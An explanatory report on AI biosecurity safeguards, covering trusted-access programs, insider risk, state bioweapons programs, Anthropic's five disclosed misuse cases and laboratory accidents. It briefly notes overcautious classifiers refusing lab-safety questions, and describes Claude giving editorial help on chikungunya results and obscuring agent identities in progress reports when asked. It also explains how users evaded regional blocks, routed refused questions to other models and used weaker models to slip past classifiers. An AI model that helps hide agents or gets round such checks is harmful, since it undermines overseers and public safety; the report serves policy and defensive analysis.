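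Claude Gov, a version of Claude for the US government, had no such limit. It ran on Amazon's networks for secret and top-secret work. Anthropic was willing to provide it without classifiers to as many authorised people as it had the computing capacity to serve, and noted that millions of Americans hold the necessary clearances. Anthropic relied on the government's vetting and on users being able to reach the model only from secure sites. In February Claude Gov was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was weaker than Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, so the lack of classifiers exposed less capability.

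The list published in February did not include everyone who could use Claude without these filters. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap that the company disclosed in its August *Risk Report*. For 11 months, the bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and Anthropic downgraded the verdict it had given in February. The company had been vetting biologists one customer at a time, apparently unaware that a much larger volume of unfiltered traffic was going through its own workforce's accounts. Nothing suggests that any contractor was trying to build a weapon.

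Anthropic's current route for biologists is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted organisations access to Mythos. According to R&D World, Anthropic developed the program with the US government and at first invited only selected American organisations. Biomedical organisations could apply by the time Mythos 5.2 was released on 9 November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the program as recently expanded.

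These users are still subject to classifiers. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a consultancy's guide for laboratories, cites Anthropic's technical documentation as showing that Mythos 5.1 runs classifiers for the same categories of danger as Fable. Vetted biologists get reduced safeguards rather than none, which is safer.

Vetted users gain at least as much from the relaxed safeguards as from the better model. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and the generally available Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards removed, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. An insider who could get the safeguards lifted on Opus 5.5 would therefore have most of what Mythos 5.2 offers for this kind of work.

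OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for biologists, in April for qualified American companies and extended it to eligible organisations worldwide in September (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have their own rules and controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. Amgen and Moderna were among the early customers. OpenAI rates a later version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, as High in biology but below Critical, the level that concerns expert help with new weapons.

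OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access. Discovery covers everyday work such as reading papers, analysing data and planning experiments. Research covers frontier work and includes a newer model based on GPT-6, which only a limited set of approved organisations can use. An organisation approved for Discovery must pass a further review to get Research access. OpenAI tells prospective customers that it also reviews requests from government and public-health teams that want to use the model for biodefence.

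OpenAI's older *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which covers its ordinary models, offers select institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects after a check of their biosafety, security and intended use. It still blocks anything OpenAI associates with making weapons. This seems a better design for guarding against insiders than the exemptions Anthropic described in February, which lifted its real-time classifiers completely. A vaccine researcher often needs the dual-use answers but almost never needs help with weaponisation, so keeping that block hinders honest users very little.

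### Vetting and the insider

All these programs first check that an institution is real, does legitimate research and can keep the model secure. They also check that the user belongs to it. These checks should stop most impostors, as well as novices, who don't belong to a laboratory. An insider can pass them without lying, because the institution is legitimate and the insider works there.

Ivins would probably have passed such vetting, since he worked for the Army, held a security clearance and had published research on anthrax vaccines. Under the terms Anthropic published in February, a scientist with his clearance and access to the right network could have used Claude without classifiers. But a panel of behavioural experts that examined his psychiatric records concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from a clearance, and that the Army could have learned of it if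 anyone had looked. An AI company that relies on government clearances also accepts people who were cleared by mistake.

Anthropic considers that an attacker might misuse exemptions by getting approved as a trusted customer or by stealing a trusted customer's access key, and it calls such misuse "unlikely, though not implausible". Neither example quite describes an employee whom the company approved in good faith and who later decides to do harm. That case is harder to prevent because there may be nothing to find when the check is done.

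Righetti counts about 150,000 Americans with doctorates in laboratory biology. If one of them carried out an attack in the 25 years from 2001, the rate would be about 0.27 per million such people a year, or one attacker in roughly 370 years among 10,000 exempt users. A single case is a very poor basis for a rate, and the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. Still, a few thousand carefully chosen scientists are unlikely to include someone who wants to cause a pandemic.

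An attacker with trusted access would be unusually dangerous. Exemptions go mostly to people who already have training, equipment and a reason to order biological materials, so trusted access removes the AI safeguard for the group that faces the fewest other obstacles. But a trained person could do much of the work without a model, and refusing access to everyone would slow thousands of legitimate projects to inconvenience a single hypothetical attacker. The case for trusted access looks strong for ordinary dual-use biology but is weaker for the narrow set of questions about weapons themselves, which few researchers need to ask.

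### Narrower grants and continued monitoring

The companies have several responses to the insider problem, and the most useful is to give fewer people access. In November 2025 Anthropic stopped exempting whole organisations and began exempting individual employees who could show a need. It still reviews security for the organisation as a whole. That month it also added criteria for judging whether an organisation's work or planned use of Claude could substantially increase the risk of harm.

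Exempting fewer people from the safeguards reduces the number of potential insiders and gives investigators a short list if something goes wrong. But a demonstrated need for access is not evidence of good intentions, because a malicious virologist needs the model for official work as much as an honest one does.

OpenAI likewise limits access to approved users, but leaves much of the choice to the customer. A verified owner or administrator must give final approval for an organisation, separately from the application, and administrators then decide which members can use the model. When an American university laboratory applies on its own, its head controls access. Administrators and laboratory heads know their colleagues far better than an AI company does, so they may notice strange behaviour. The arrangement offers no protection if the head of the laboratory is the insider.

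OpenAI also forbids customers from sharing their credentials or offering the model to outsiders through their own products. This reduces the chance that approving one customer will give hundreds of unknown people access.

The other main response is to keep monitoring users after approving them. Anthropic monitors how trusted customers use its models and looks for leaked access keys. In September 2026 it reported blocking scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. So a company can sometimes detect misuse by trained people, but with approved users it has to distinguish dangerous requests from the work it gave them access to do.

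AI companies could usefully compare what a person asks with the project they described when they applied. A scientist approved to study one disease who begins asking about another may just have a new idea, but the change is worth asking their employer about. Anthropic and OpenAI both ask applicants about their intended use, so they already have the descriptions they would need for this comparison.

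OpenAI's monitoring is stricter for Discovery than for Research. This suits the scientists with the most demanding work, whom a sensitive monitor would interrupt constantly. But a defence against insiders should monitor people more strictly when they have the strongest model and the most freedom to use it, and here they get less scrutiny. OpenAI evidently relies on the additional review before approval to make up for this, but that review assesses the organisation, so an insider can pass it.

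Monitoring also needs records. An insider's project could last much longer than the 30 days for which Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models by default. If nothing looked suspicious in the first month, the early questions might be deleted before a later one revealed their purpose. Keeping everything for a year would help investigators, but drug companies would be reluctant to let their confidential research be stored for that long, and thieves would want to steal it.

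Anthropic plans a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run automated monitoring on prompts and answers stored on the customer's own systems, so that Anthropic would not have to retain them. Until it is ready, some cybersecurity customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from keeping their data can use Mythos 5.2 on those terms. The company describes no such exception for life-science customers.

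Storing the records with the customer could allow longer retention, since the customer would have less reason to worry about its secrets getting out. It would also make the outcome depend more on the customer. An alert about a scientist is useful only if it reaches someone else who can act on it. The Army had the late-night access records for Ivins's laboratory in 2001, but investigators didn't see a pattern in them until years later.

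## State programs

People working in a state program don't have to hide the project from their employer, as an insider would, because the employer runs it and hides it from everyone else. The Soviet Union had the largest known program. Its main organisation, Biopreparat, presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, an online research summary, puts its staff at 30,000 to 40,000 people at dozens of sites. Other estimates differ, partly because some include the military's own laboratories, but even 30,000 is more than six times the staff of the American program in the Second World War.

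The Soviet Union built up Biopreparat in the years after it signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Western governments suspected a secret program, especially after an accident at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned how large it was only when senior scientists defected. Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, did so in 1992.

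Most of Biopreparat's staff did not know what they were working for. Anthropic says that thousands of researchers there thought they were doing basic or defensive science, and that Alibek described colleagues who learned the truth only after promotion to an inner circle. A scientist in such a program could honestly tell a chatbot that they were working on a vaccine, so even a perfect test of the user's sincerity would not reveal the program's purpose.

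### What the American government alleges today

Each year the US State Department assesses whether other countries are keeping their arms-control commitments. Its April 2025 report (State Department, 2025) includes findings on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the Convention. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department wrote that China's military had continued research on biology and toxins with potential military applications in 2024, and was using AI in the work. The department also raised concerns about research in the other three countries. In its 2021 report, it judged that Russia and North Korea had offensive programs and were violating the Convention.

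According to Anthropic's summary, the US intelligence agencies' 2026 Annual Threat Assessment also says that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs, and that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats". Anthropic cited the assessment when explaining why Claude Fable 5 blocked so much biology.

These are one government's judgements about its rivals, and most of the evidence behind them is secret. The Federation of American Scientists article *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an edition of the report from the first Trump administration for offering little evidence. American intelligence has also been wrong before, underestimating the Soviet program for years and judging in 2002 that Iraq had an active biological weapons program, which investigators could not find after the invasion.

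A government may also have a bioweapons program without planning to use the weapons. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) thought states were unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. It was more worried about terrorists and lone actors, who have repeatedly attempted such attacks.

### Anthropic's five cases

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. It knew of no other private company that had disclosed such evidence about its own product. The scientists had evaded the controls that block Claude in certain countries and had taken other steps to hide their identities or the purpose of their work. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries. It described a state or military connection in four of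 the cases, but NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that the company suspected an affiliation in all five.

The most worrying request came in May 2026, when someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to work at a military research institute. Anthropic's classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application, but the company still investigated because of the military institute.

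The investigators found a commercial platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. When Claude refused a question, the platform could send it to a competitor's model. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not say which model that was or whether it answered. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days. The classifier stopped one document, but the chikungunya research continued, and Claude later gave editorial help with some of its written results.

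In the bird flu case, the safeguards limited the quality of the help. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how the virus adapts to mammals and causes severe disease. Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that they gave mostly clerical help with analysing data and planning studies. That is plausible for such weak models, though the researcher presumably found the answers useful enough to keep sending messages. The plan was at a very early stage, but the research group probably had the virus.

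The classifiers mostly did not block the other three projects. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. It proposed research at a state-associated laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although Anthropic notes that the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen what makes the virus dangerous.

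The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. In one, a researcher in a state-supported program was looking for painkillers and antidepressants, but the molecules under study included relatives of paralysing toxins that are subject to export controls. In the other, a researcher worked on redesigned toxins for a national research program, mostly with stated medical aims, and told Claude to be vague about the identity of some agents in quarterly progress reports.

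None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. The cases therefore show how the company's narrower classifiers performed against trained scientists but give no direct evidence about the much broader block on Fable.

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science and some had notable dual-use potential, but the company gave no number for either group. McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described all 35 as potentially concerning, which overstates the finding. The review could count only work that Anthropic was able to link to such an institution, so it would have missed scientists who reached Claude through a reseller without revealing their employer.

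### Why two cases passed "by design"

Anthropic writes that the work on venoms and toxins "proceeded largely unimpeded by our biological safety classifier", and that this was "by design". It had built the classifier to keep novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The two researchers were experts studying new molecules that could not start an epidemic, so almost none of that description fit their work.

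The company was not admitting to a malfunction or to any intent to help these particular people. A classifier broad enough to stop the venom project would also have stopped much painkiller research. A company worried mainly about pandemics can reasonably tolerate more risk from a toxin than from a contagious virus.

A government might rank the dangers differently, however. If states avoid biological weapons because they cannot control where a disease spreads, a noncontagious agent lacks that drawback. The classifier's focus on pandemics therefore gives less protection against some agents that a military might find more practical. Hersman and Nelson similarly complained that the testing of AI models concentrates too heavily on contagious viruses.

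Anthropic concludes more generally from the two cases that classifiers can't reliably detect a user's intent in highly technical work, so they can't allow beneficial uses while preventing harmful ones. The company now thinks trusted access is the only safe way to offer its best biological capabilities. Such access would exclude scientists at the institutions it worries about, along with honest scientists in the same countries.

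### Were these weapons programs?

Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication, told The New York Times that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Anthropic itself concludes only that state actors of concern are doing significant dual-use research and routinely evade its controls to use Claude for it. It does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence that Claude is currently contributing to an imminent biological threat.

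Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can determine from the cases "what, if any, relationship this research had" to a state weapons program. All the pathogens occur naturally somewhere and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military institute may study them to protect its soldiers, which is why the American military funds research on infectious diseases. To judge a project, Koblentz would want to know what the researcher had published, who paid for the work, what else the institution did, and whether there was other evidence of a weapons program in that country.

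He accepts that the secrecy could be a warning sign, but thinks the scientists may simply have wanted the most powerful tools for their research and careers. Another expert, whom Gounder does not name, also thought the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as their American and European counterparts.

Koblentz's reading fits the published facts better than Weber's. In a country where Anthropic offers no service, even a student who wants help with an essay has to evade the regional block, so evasion is weak evidence that someone is a weapons scientist. The request for vague progress reports is more suspicious, but scientists also keep unpublished results from rivals, and may not want to reveal a government project to a foreign company. Anthropic may have given governments stronger evidence that it didn't publish. Outsiders can't check because it withheld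 the names, which is fair because the people concerned may be innocent.

An institution's name is weak evidence that its researchers are developing weapons, as the example of the United States shows. Gounder reports that a new biodefence agreement could move up to 2 billion dollars from the National Institutes of Health to the Pentagon. A foreign AI company that treated military funding as a warning sign would flag many American virologists.

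Yet Biopreparat is also a reason not to dismiss the cases. Its scientists published ordinary research and many believed in its peaceful purpose, so a sincere user with a good publication record could still be working for a weapons program. An intelligence agency could use the conversations to decide where to look, but they aren't enough to establish whether the user is working for such a program.

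### What each safeguard does to a state

Regional blocks are the first obstacle for most of the governments that Washington accuses, since Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Scientists got past the blocks in all five cases, but the blocks still make access more expensive and less convenient, and they give the company a simple reason to close an account. In both toxin cases, Anthropic banned the users for breaking its rules on supported regions, without having to prove what their biology work was for.

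The blocks also push ordinary scientists towards the same resellers that a government weapons program might use. Because a reseller conceals the customer's identity and employer, Anthropic loses the information it says it needs to tell legitimate research from dangerous research.

Account bans are also weak against an organisation. A novice who loses an account may give up or lose weeks of work, but a state institute has other staff, other accounts and money to pay intermediaries. The investigation that leads to a ban may be more useful than the ban. Anthropic observes that researchers inadvertently reveal secrets to Claude, and that this can give governments early warning of dangerous work.

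Bans cut off that source of warning. An intelligence service might prefer to let a suspicious scientist keep using the model, but a company that agreed would knowingly be helping with the research. Anthropic's practice of banning the users and passing on what it learned is easier to defend, although the users may move to an unmonitored model. Gounder notes that American law did not require the company to publish any of this, so what outsiders learn about state use of AI depends largely on what companies choose to disclose.

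Classifiers did more than either of the other measures. They blocked the chikungunya application and kept the bird flu researcher on weak models, which is a good result for a system designed to stop novices. But a trained virologist already knows most of the information the classifier blocks, and can take a refused question to another company's model.

The most useful AI tools for such a scientist may be specialised ones rather than chatbots. Kaelber, a researcher who uses AI in bioengineering, argues that specialised tools matter most for designing biological molecules. He therefore expects stronger safeguards on the leading chatbots to do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks. Many of the specialised tools are open to anyone, and a classifier on Claude does not restrict their use.

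Closed weights keep a state from running the best models privately, unless it steals the weights or trains its own model on a better one's answers. A government that can't do either may settle for an open model. Anthropic's cases on conventional weapons show how this can work. A China-based developer of military targeting software used a model on an internal network alongside Claude. Anthropic linked the developer to Chinese research institutions, including one belonging to the army. A missile-building group in northern Yemen had already made simulation tools that worked offline, so it could continue some of its work after Anthropic banned it. Unlike software, biology requires laboratory work that a model can't supply, but a state already has laboratories.

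Weber wants to deny these models to Russian, Chinese and North Korean researchers, on the grounds that their governments are still developing banned weapons. The measures can partly do this by forcing a state's scientists to use weaker models or wait some months until an open model catches up. A delay of months is a small gain against a program that may run for decades, though it is easy for the companies to impose.

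### What a state could gain from AI

The developers rank states below novices because a government can already hire experts. This is convincing for Russia or China, which have many, but less so for a poor or isolated state with few trained biologists, which may be closer to a well-funded terrorist group than to a great power. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, polled over 100 national security specialists. The specialists saw the main threat in AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states, and 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or would do so within two to three years.

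AI could help even a state with plenty of experts keep a weapons program secret. Kaelber writes that about one in a thousand proteins designed to bind to a target worked in 2022, compared with about half in 2025. A small team can therefore make progress that once required a much larger one, and he expects team sizes to keep shrinking. His example comes from medicine, but if the same happened in a weapons program, fewer people would know about it. The West learned the scale of Biopreparat from defectors, and a program with a few dozen staff would have far fewer potential defectors.

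Much of Biopreparat's workforce produced and tested weapons in bulk, work that design software does not replace. A state that wanted a large arsenal would still need factories, which other governments might notice. A state that wanted only to know how to make a weapon quickly could run a much smaller program. AI would help most with this second kind of program, which is also the hardest to distinguish from legitimate research.

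### Denying a loner, deterring a government

RAND published an analysis in August 2026 that treats different types of attackers as separate problems. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that the analysts sorted them into six groups, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state whose AI and life sciences nearly match America's. They considered only events about ten times as bad as Covid-19 or worse.

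The analysts found that the attackers who are easiest to stop are often the hardest to deter, and vice versa. An ideologically driven group may not care about retaliation, but it depends on information and materials that companies can withhold. A state can produce or buy almost anything it needs, but it has territory, an economy and leaders who want to stay in power, so other governments can threaten it with consequences that would mean little to a lone attacker.

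RAND recommends nine measures in four classes: limiting access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, looking for early signs of misuse, and deterring attacks. Under one proposal, AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies would pool their warnings, since each may see only a harmless-looking part of a larger plan. This could help in a case like the chikungunya one, where Anthropic saw the application, another AI company may have received the refused questions, and a supplier might later see an order. But several of the measures would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. A foreign government that buys from its own suppliers would also leave fewer traces for American companies to share.

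Deterrence by punishment requires the victim to know who was responsible. Biological attacks are difficult to attribute, as the investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters showed. Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of a virus that already circulates, such as chikungunya, would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak. A state that expected to escape blame would have less reason to fear retaliation. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, devotes a chapter to attribution as a form of deterrence and to the remaining obstacles to it.

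Another approach is to reduce what an enemy gains from an attack by detecting outbreaks early and protecting people quickly. RAND's report treats public health preparedness as deterrence in this sense, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Kaelber also puts the ability to fight pandemics of known viruses at the centre of defence. Preparedness has a great advantage over punishment because it works even if nobody learns who caused an outbreak, or if the outbreak was natural. Mauroni doubts most of the warnings about AI but wants to spend money on natural pandemics, so he and those who take the warnings seriously could agree on much of the budget.

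RAND's choice of scale makes states look easier to deter than they might be in general. A pandemic ten times as bad as Covid-19 would almost certainly reach the country that started it, and Olvera's specialists noted that an attacker can't vaccinate its own side without revealing the plan. Most governments would therefore have a strong reason to hold back even without a threat of retaliation. A small, deniable toxin attack is less dangerous to the attacker, so deterring it depends much more on attribution.

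Deterrence also applies to the decision to use a weapon. A government that never intends to attack may still want a secret program, as insurance or because it suspects its rivals of having one. Its scientists would still make and handle dangerous agents, and threats of retaliation would not make their laboratories safer.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is the main legal barrier to state programs. Nearly every country has joined it, and it prohibits them from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents and toxins "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also gives governments a shared rule for judging one another, and a state that admitted to having such weapons would be admitting a violation.

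The Biological Weapons Convention's central test is purpose, so it has the same weakness as a classifier. An inspector who found a dangerous virus in a freezer would still have to decide whether the laboratory was making a vaccine or a weapon. The Convention has no inspectors, only a support office with a handful of staff and no power to investigate. The treaty against chemical weapons, by comparison, has an international organisation that checks declared sites. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories each year, but many send nothing and nobody verifies what the others send.

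In the 1990s, governments began negotiating a system of declarations and visits to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. The first objection was reasonable, because a biological program can be small and can use the same equipment as a vaccine factory. But occasional visits could still have made cheating harder, and the Soviet Biopreparat program shows how large a program could grow without them.

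A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where Russia, China and the United States each have a veto. In 2022 Russia used this procedure to accuse the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological program and asked the Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with it. Most governments considered the accusation baseless, but the procedure included no neutral inspection that could have shown this.

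In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Software could help analysts search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a hidden program. But it could not be used to inspect a closed laboratory, and a country accused based on an American AI system's findings would probably dispute them.

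AI companies' records could also provide evidence. Anthropic argues that companies like it can now see activity that governments and international organisations cannot. For a treaty complaint, however, other countries would want to know the scientists' identities and examine the conversations, and Anthropic has published neither. Its September report could lead other countries to question a government privately, but nobody could confirm the answers without independent access to the laboratories.

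## Unintended laboratory releases

In 1979 an accident in the Soviet weapons program killed dozens of people in a Soviet city. Accidents like this fall outside a threat model built on malice, because there may be no dangerous request to block and nobody with bad intentions to detect. The cause may be a missing filter or a leaking bag, which nobody would think to discuss with a chatbot. Vetting doesn't help much either, since an honest scientist at a respectable institute can still make a mistake.

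Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, counted 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. The count is a poor measure of how often containment fails, because laboratories have little reason to publicise a leak that infects no one.

### Three accidents traced to a laboratory

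On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. In 1992 and 1993, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to pay compensation (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994).

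More than nine in ten of the patients whose locations could be mapped had lived or worked in a strip about 4 km long, running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line. Five victims had only visited the area for army reserve classes, which began on 2 April. The first illnesses came two days later. According to airport weather records, 2 April was the only day in that period when the wind blew along the line.

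This is strong evidence of where and when the spores escaped, but not of how. Dhawan and colleagues report that staff removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, sequenced DNA from the tissue of two victims and found that an ordinary strain had killed them, with no sign of genetic engineering.

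The SARS coronavirus infected six laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing between August 2003 and April 2004, after the epidemic had ended. In Singapore, a student working on West Nile virus did not know that the samples also contained SARS. Investigators later found the contamination in the vials. In Taiwan, a military scientist hurrying to catch a flight cleaned up a leak from a waste bag without proper protection, then travelled to a conference while infected. Neither the student nor the scientist infected anyone else.

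In Beijing, four people at the national virology institute caught SARS. One of them, a student who did not work with the virus, infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five others. Officials quarantined 747 people. Investigators traced the outbreak to the institute and found that a researcher had failed to inactivate a sample before taking it out of containment, but they never learned exactly how the student had caught the virus. Across the three cities, 13 people fell ill and one died.

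The virus that escaped at Pirbright, in southern England, caused foot-and-mouth disease, which mainly affects livestock. The government announced the outbreak on 3 August 2007. It reached eight premises and infected 278 animals, and the authorities culled 1,578 animals. Dhawan and colleagues put the losses at £200 million. The virus matched a 1967 strain that no longer circulated but was in use at both a vaccine plant and a government-backed research institute on the site. Investigators found a damaged waste pipe between the two. Construction vehicles had probably carried contaminated mud to the farms on their tyres. Each organisation blamed the other, and the investigation never established which had released the virus.

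### The influenza of 1977

In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus began to spread in north-eastern China, and it soon reached the Soviet Union and the rest of the world. Most of those who fell ill were under about 25, since H1N1 had disappeared in 1957 and young people had no immunity to it. The illness was usually mild, and estimates of the number of deaths vary widely. The virus's genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. Influenza viruses change constantly as they spread, so one that had circulated unnoticed for 27 years should have looked quite different. The simplest explanation is that the virus had been kept frozen during that time.

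*The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* identifies a laboratory accident or an escape from a live-vaccine trial as the most likely source. In a vaccine trial, researchers would have deliberately given people a weakened virus, which then spread to others. That spread would still be an unintended release, but better laboratory containment would not have prevented it. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that experts at a 1976 World Health Organization (WHO) meeting urged extreme caution about live vaccines made from another H1N1 strain, because several investigators reportedly planned to make them. The warning makes a vaccine trial plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone tested the 1950 virus.

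Not everyone accepts the freezer explanation. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* calls the origin unknown and notes that one part of the virus resembles a 1947 strain. The 1977 virus may therefore have been a mixture of strains, which could have formed naturally or in a laboratory. The paper also argues that a responsible laboratory would have admitted the release by now. That argument is weak because Soviet and Russian leaders took 13 years to admit a much smaller accident at Sverdlovsk. A frozen source remains the best explanation, but nobody has identified the institution or the country.

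The origin of Covid-19 is also disputed. A WHO advisory group considers spread from animals the best-supported hypothesis, but it cannot rule out a laboratory accident without information that it requested and has not received.

### Accidents in secret programs and ordinary laboratories

In August 2026, Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to Covid-19, said he worried less about a government choosing to use a biological weapon than about "an accidental release from a deliberate program", according to Axios' *A convergence of biological risks*. Jha has a commercial interest in the subject, as he has since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats. But his reasoning is sound, because deterring a government from using a weapon doesn't make its laboratories safer.

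There is little historical evidence for his scenario. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* treats Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state weapons program since the treaty banning such programs came into force, although it considers it nearly certain that others happened. One alleged case, in Russia in 1999, rests on a single writer's account. Governments conceal these programs, so the short list doesn't show that accidents in them are rare.

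Secrecy also makes an accident more dangerous. The military did not tell Sverdlovsk's city officials what had happened, and doctors confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, nine days after the release. By then at least 14 people had died, judging by the dates that Meselson and colleagues collected. A contagious virus, unlike anthrax, could have spread from person to person during those nine days.

Accidents in ordinary research may deserve as much attention. CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) finds that policymakers have historically underrated the risks from well-intentioned scientists' routine work, even as high-risk laboratories and dangerous incidents became more common. Better reporting could explain some of the rise in incidents. But the SARS infections and the Pirbright leak support the concern about routine work, because nobody involved was trying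 to make a weapon or even a more dangerous virus.

### What AI safeguards can do

Safeguards built against attackers may also prevent some accidents. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier spread, often to learn how a pandemic might start. Bettelheim and Owens note that two of the five cases Anthropic disclosed in September involved such research, and Anthropic named an accident as one of the dangers in its bird flu case. If a blocked request leads an honest scientist to give up such an experiment, the enhanced virus that could have escaped is never made.

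Nobody knows how often a refusal prevents an unintended release. A trained virologist can often carry on without the model, as the chikungunya researchers did after Anthropic's classifier blocked help with their grant application. A refusal might even make the experiment less safe if the model would have flagged an error in the plan.

Refusing to answer safety questions could cause direct harm. The scientist in Taiwan needed to clean up a spill properly, and the researcher in Beijing needed a reliable way to make a sample harmless. Someone in their position today might ask a chatbot. The question would name a dangerous virus and describe handling it, so a classifier could easily block it by mistake. Claude Fable 5 passes virology questions to a weaker model, which would probably give some answer. A model that refused could leave a student to guess at the safe procedure.

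The student should ask the laboratory's safety officer first, but accidents often happen in laboratories with poor safety arrangements. Developers could check for this problem at little expense by giving each new model a fixed set of questions about spills, exposures, waste and protective equipment. They could publish how often it refused and how often it was wrong. No developer appears to have published such a test.

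AI could also increase the number of accidents by speeding up research. If a laboratory runs twice as many experiments with a dangerous pathogen, each one has to be about half as risky to keep the expected number of accidents the same. Models might offset some of the added risk by catching mistakes in a plan or letting scientists test ideas on a computer instead of with live virus.

They might also bring less experienced people into dangerous work. A former health official from the Trump administration told Axios that AI gives "people with some limited experience" a better chance of successful experiments. But an experiment can succeed without being done safely, and the student in Singapore had received too little training for a high-containment laboratory. CNAS adds that automated laboratories could suffer the kinds of failure long seen in other complex automated systems, and that competition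 could lead companies and countries to put speed ahead of safety.

The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger. No published case seems to link a laboratory release to an AI model's advice. The uplift trials were designed to measure whether people completed a task, not how safely they worked. Serious accidents are too rare to measure in a trial, but researchers could have people work on harmless material with and without AI and compare how often they make smaller errors, such as skipping a disinfection step.

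### Biosafety rules and incident reports

The most direct measures against accidents are improvements to equipment, training and working habits. WHO investigators found that staff at the Taiwanese laboratory worked shifts of 12 to 14 hours and had no procedure for reporting incidents. In Singapore, investigators found missing or defective equipment and poor records. People at Pirbright had long known about the damaged pipes. Managers could have corrected all these problems without judging anyone's intentions.

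Prompt reporting can stop one accident from leading to another. Two students at the Beijing institute caught SARS in February 2004, weeks before the student who started the outbreak fell ill. Officials confirmed the February infections only in May. If the institute had recognised and reported them at once, it might have stopped the work in time to prevent the outbreak.

Dhawan and colleagues observe that countries enforce reporting rules more strictly for animal diseases than for human ones. A government must report an animal outbreak within 24 hours of confirming it, and a delay can bring trade bans and fines. The international rules on human disease carry no tangible penalty.

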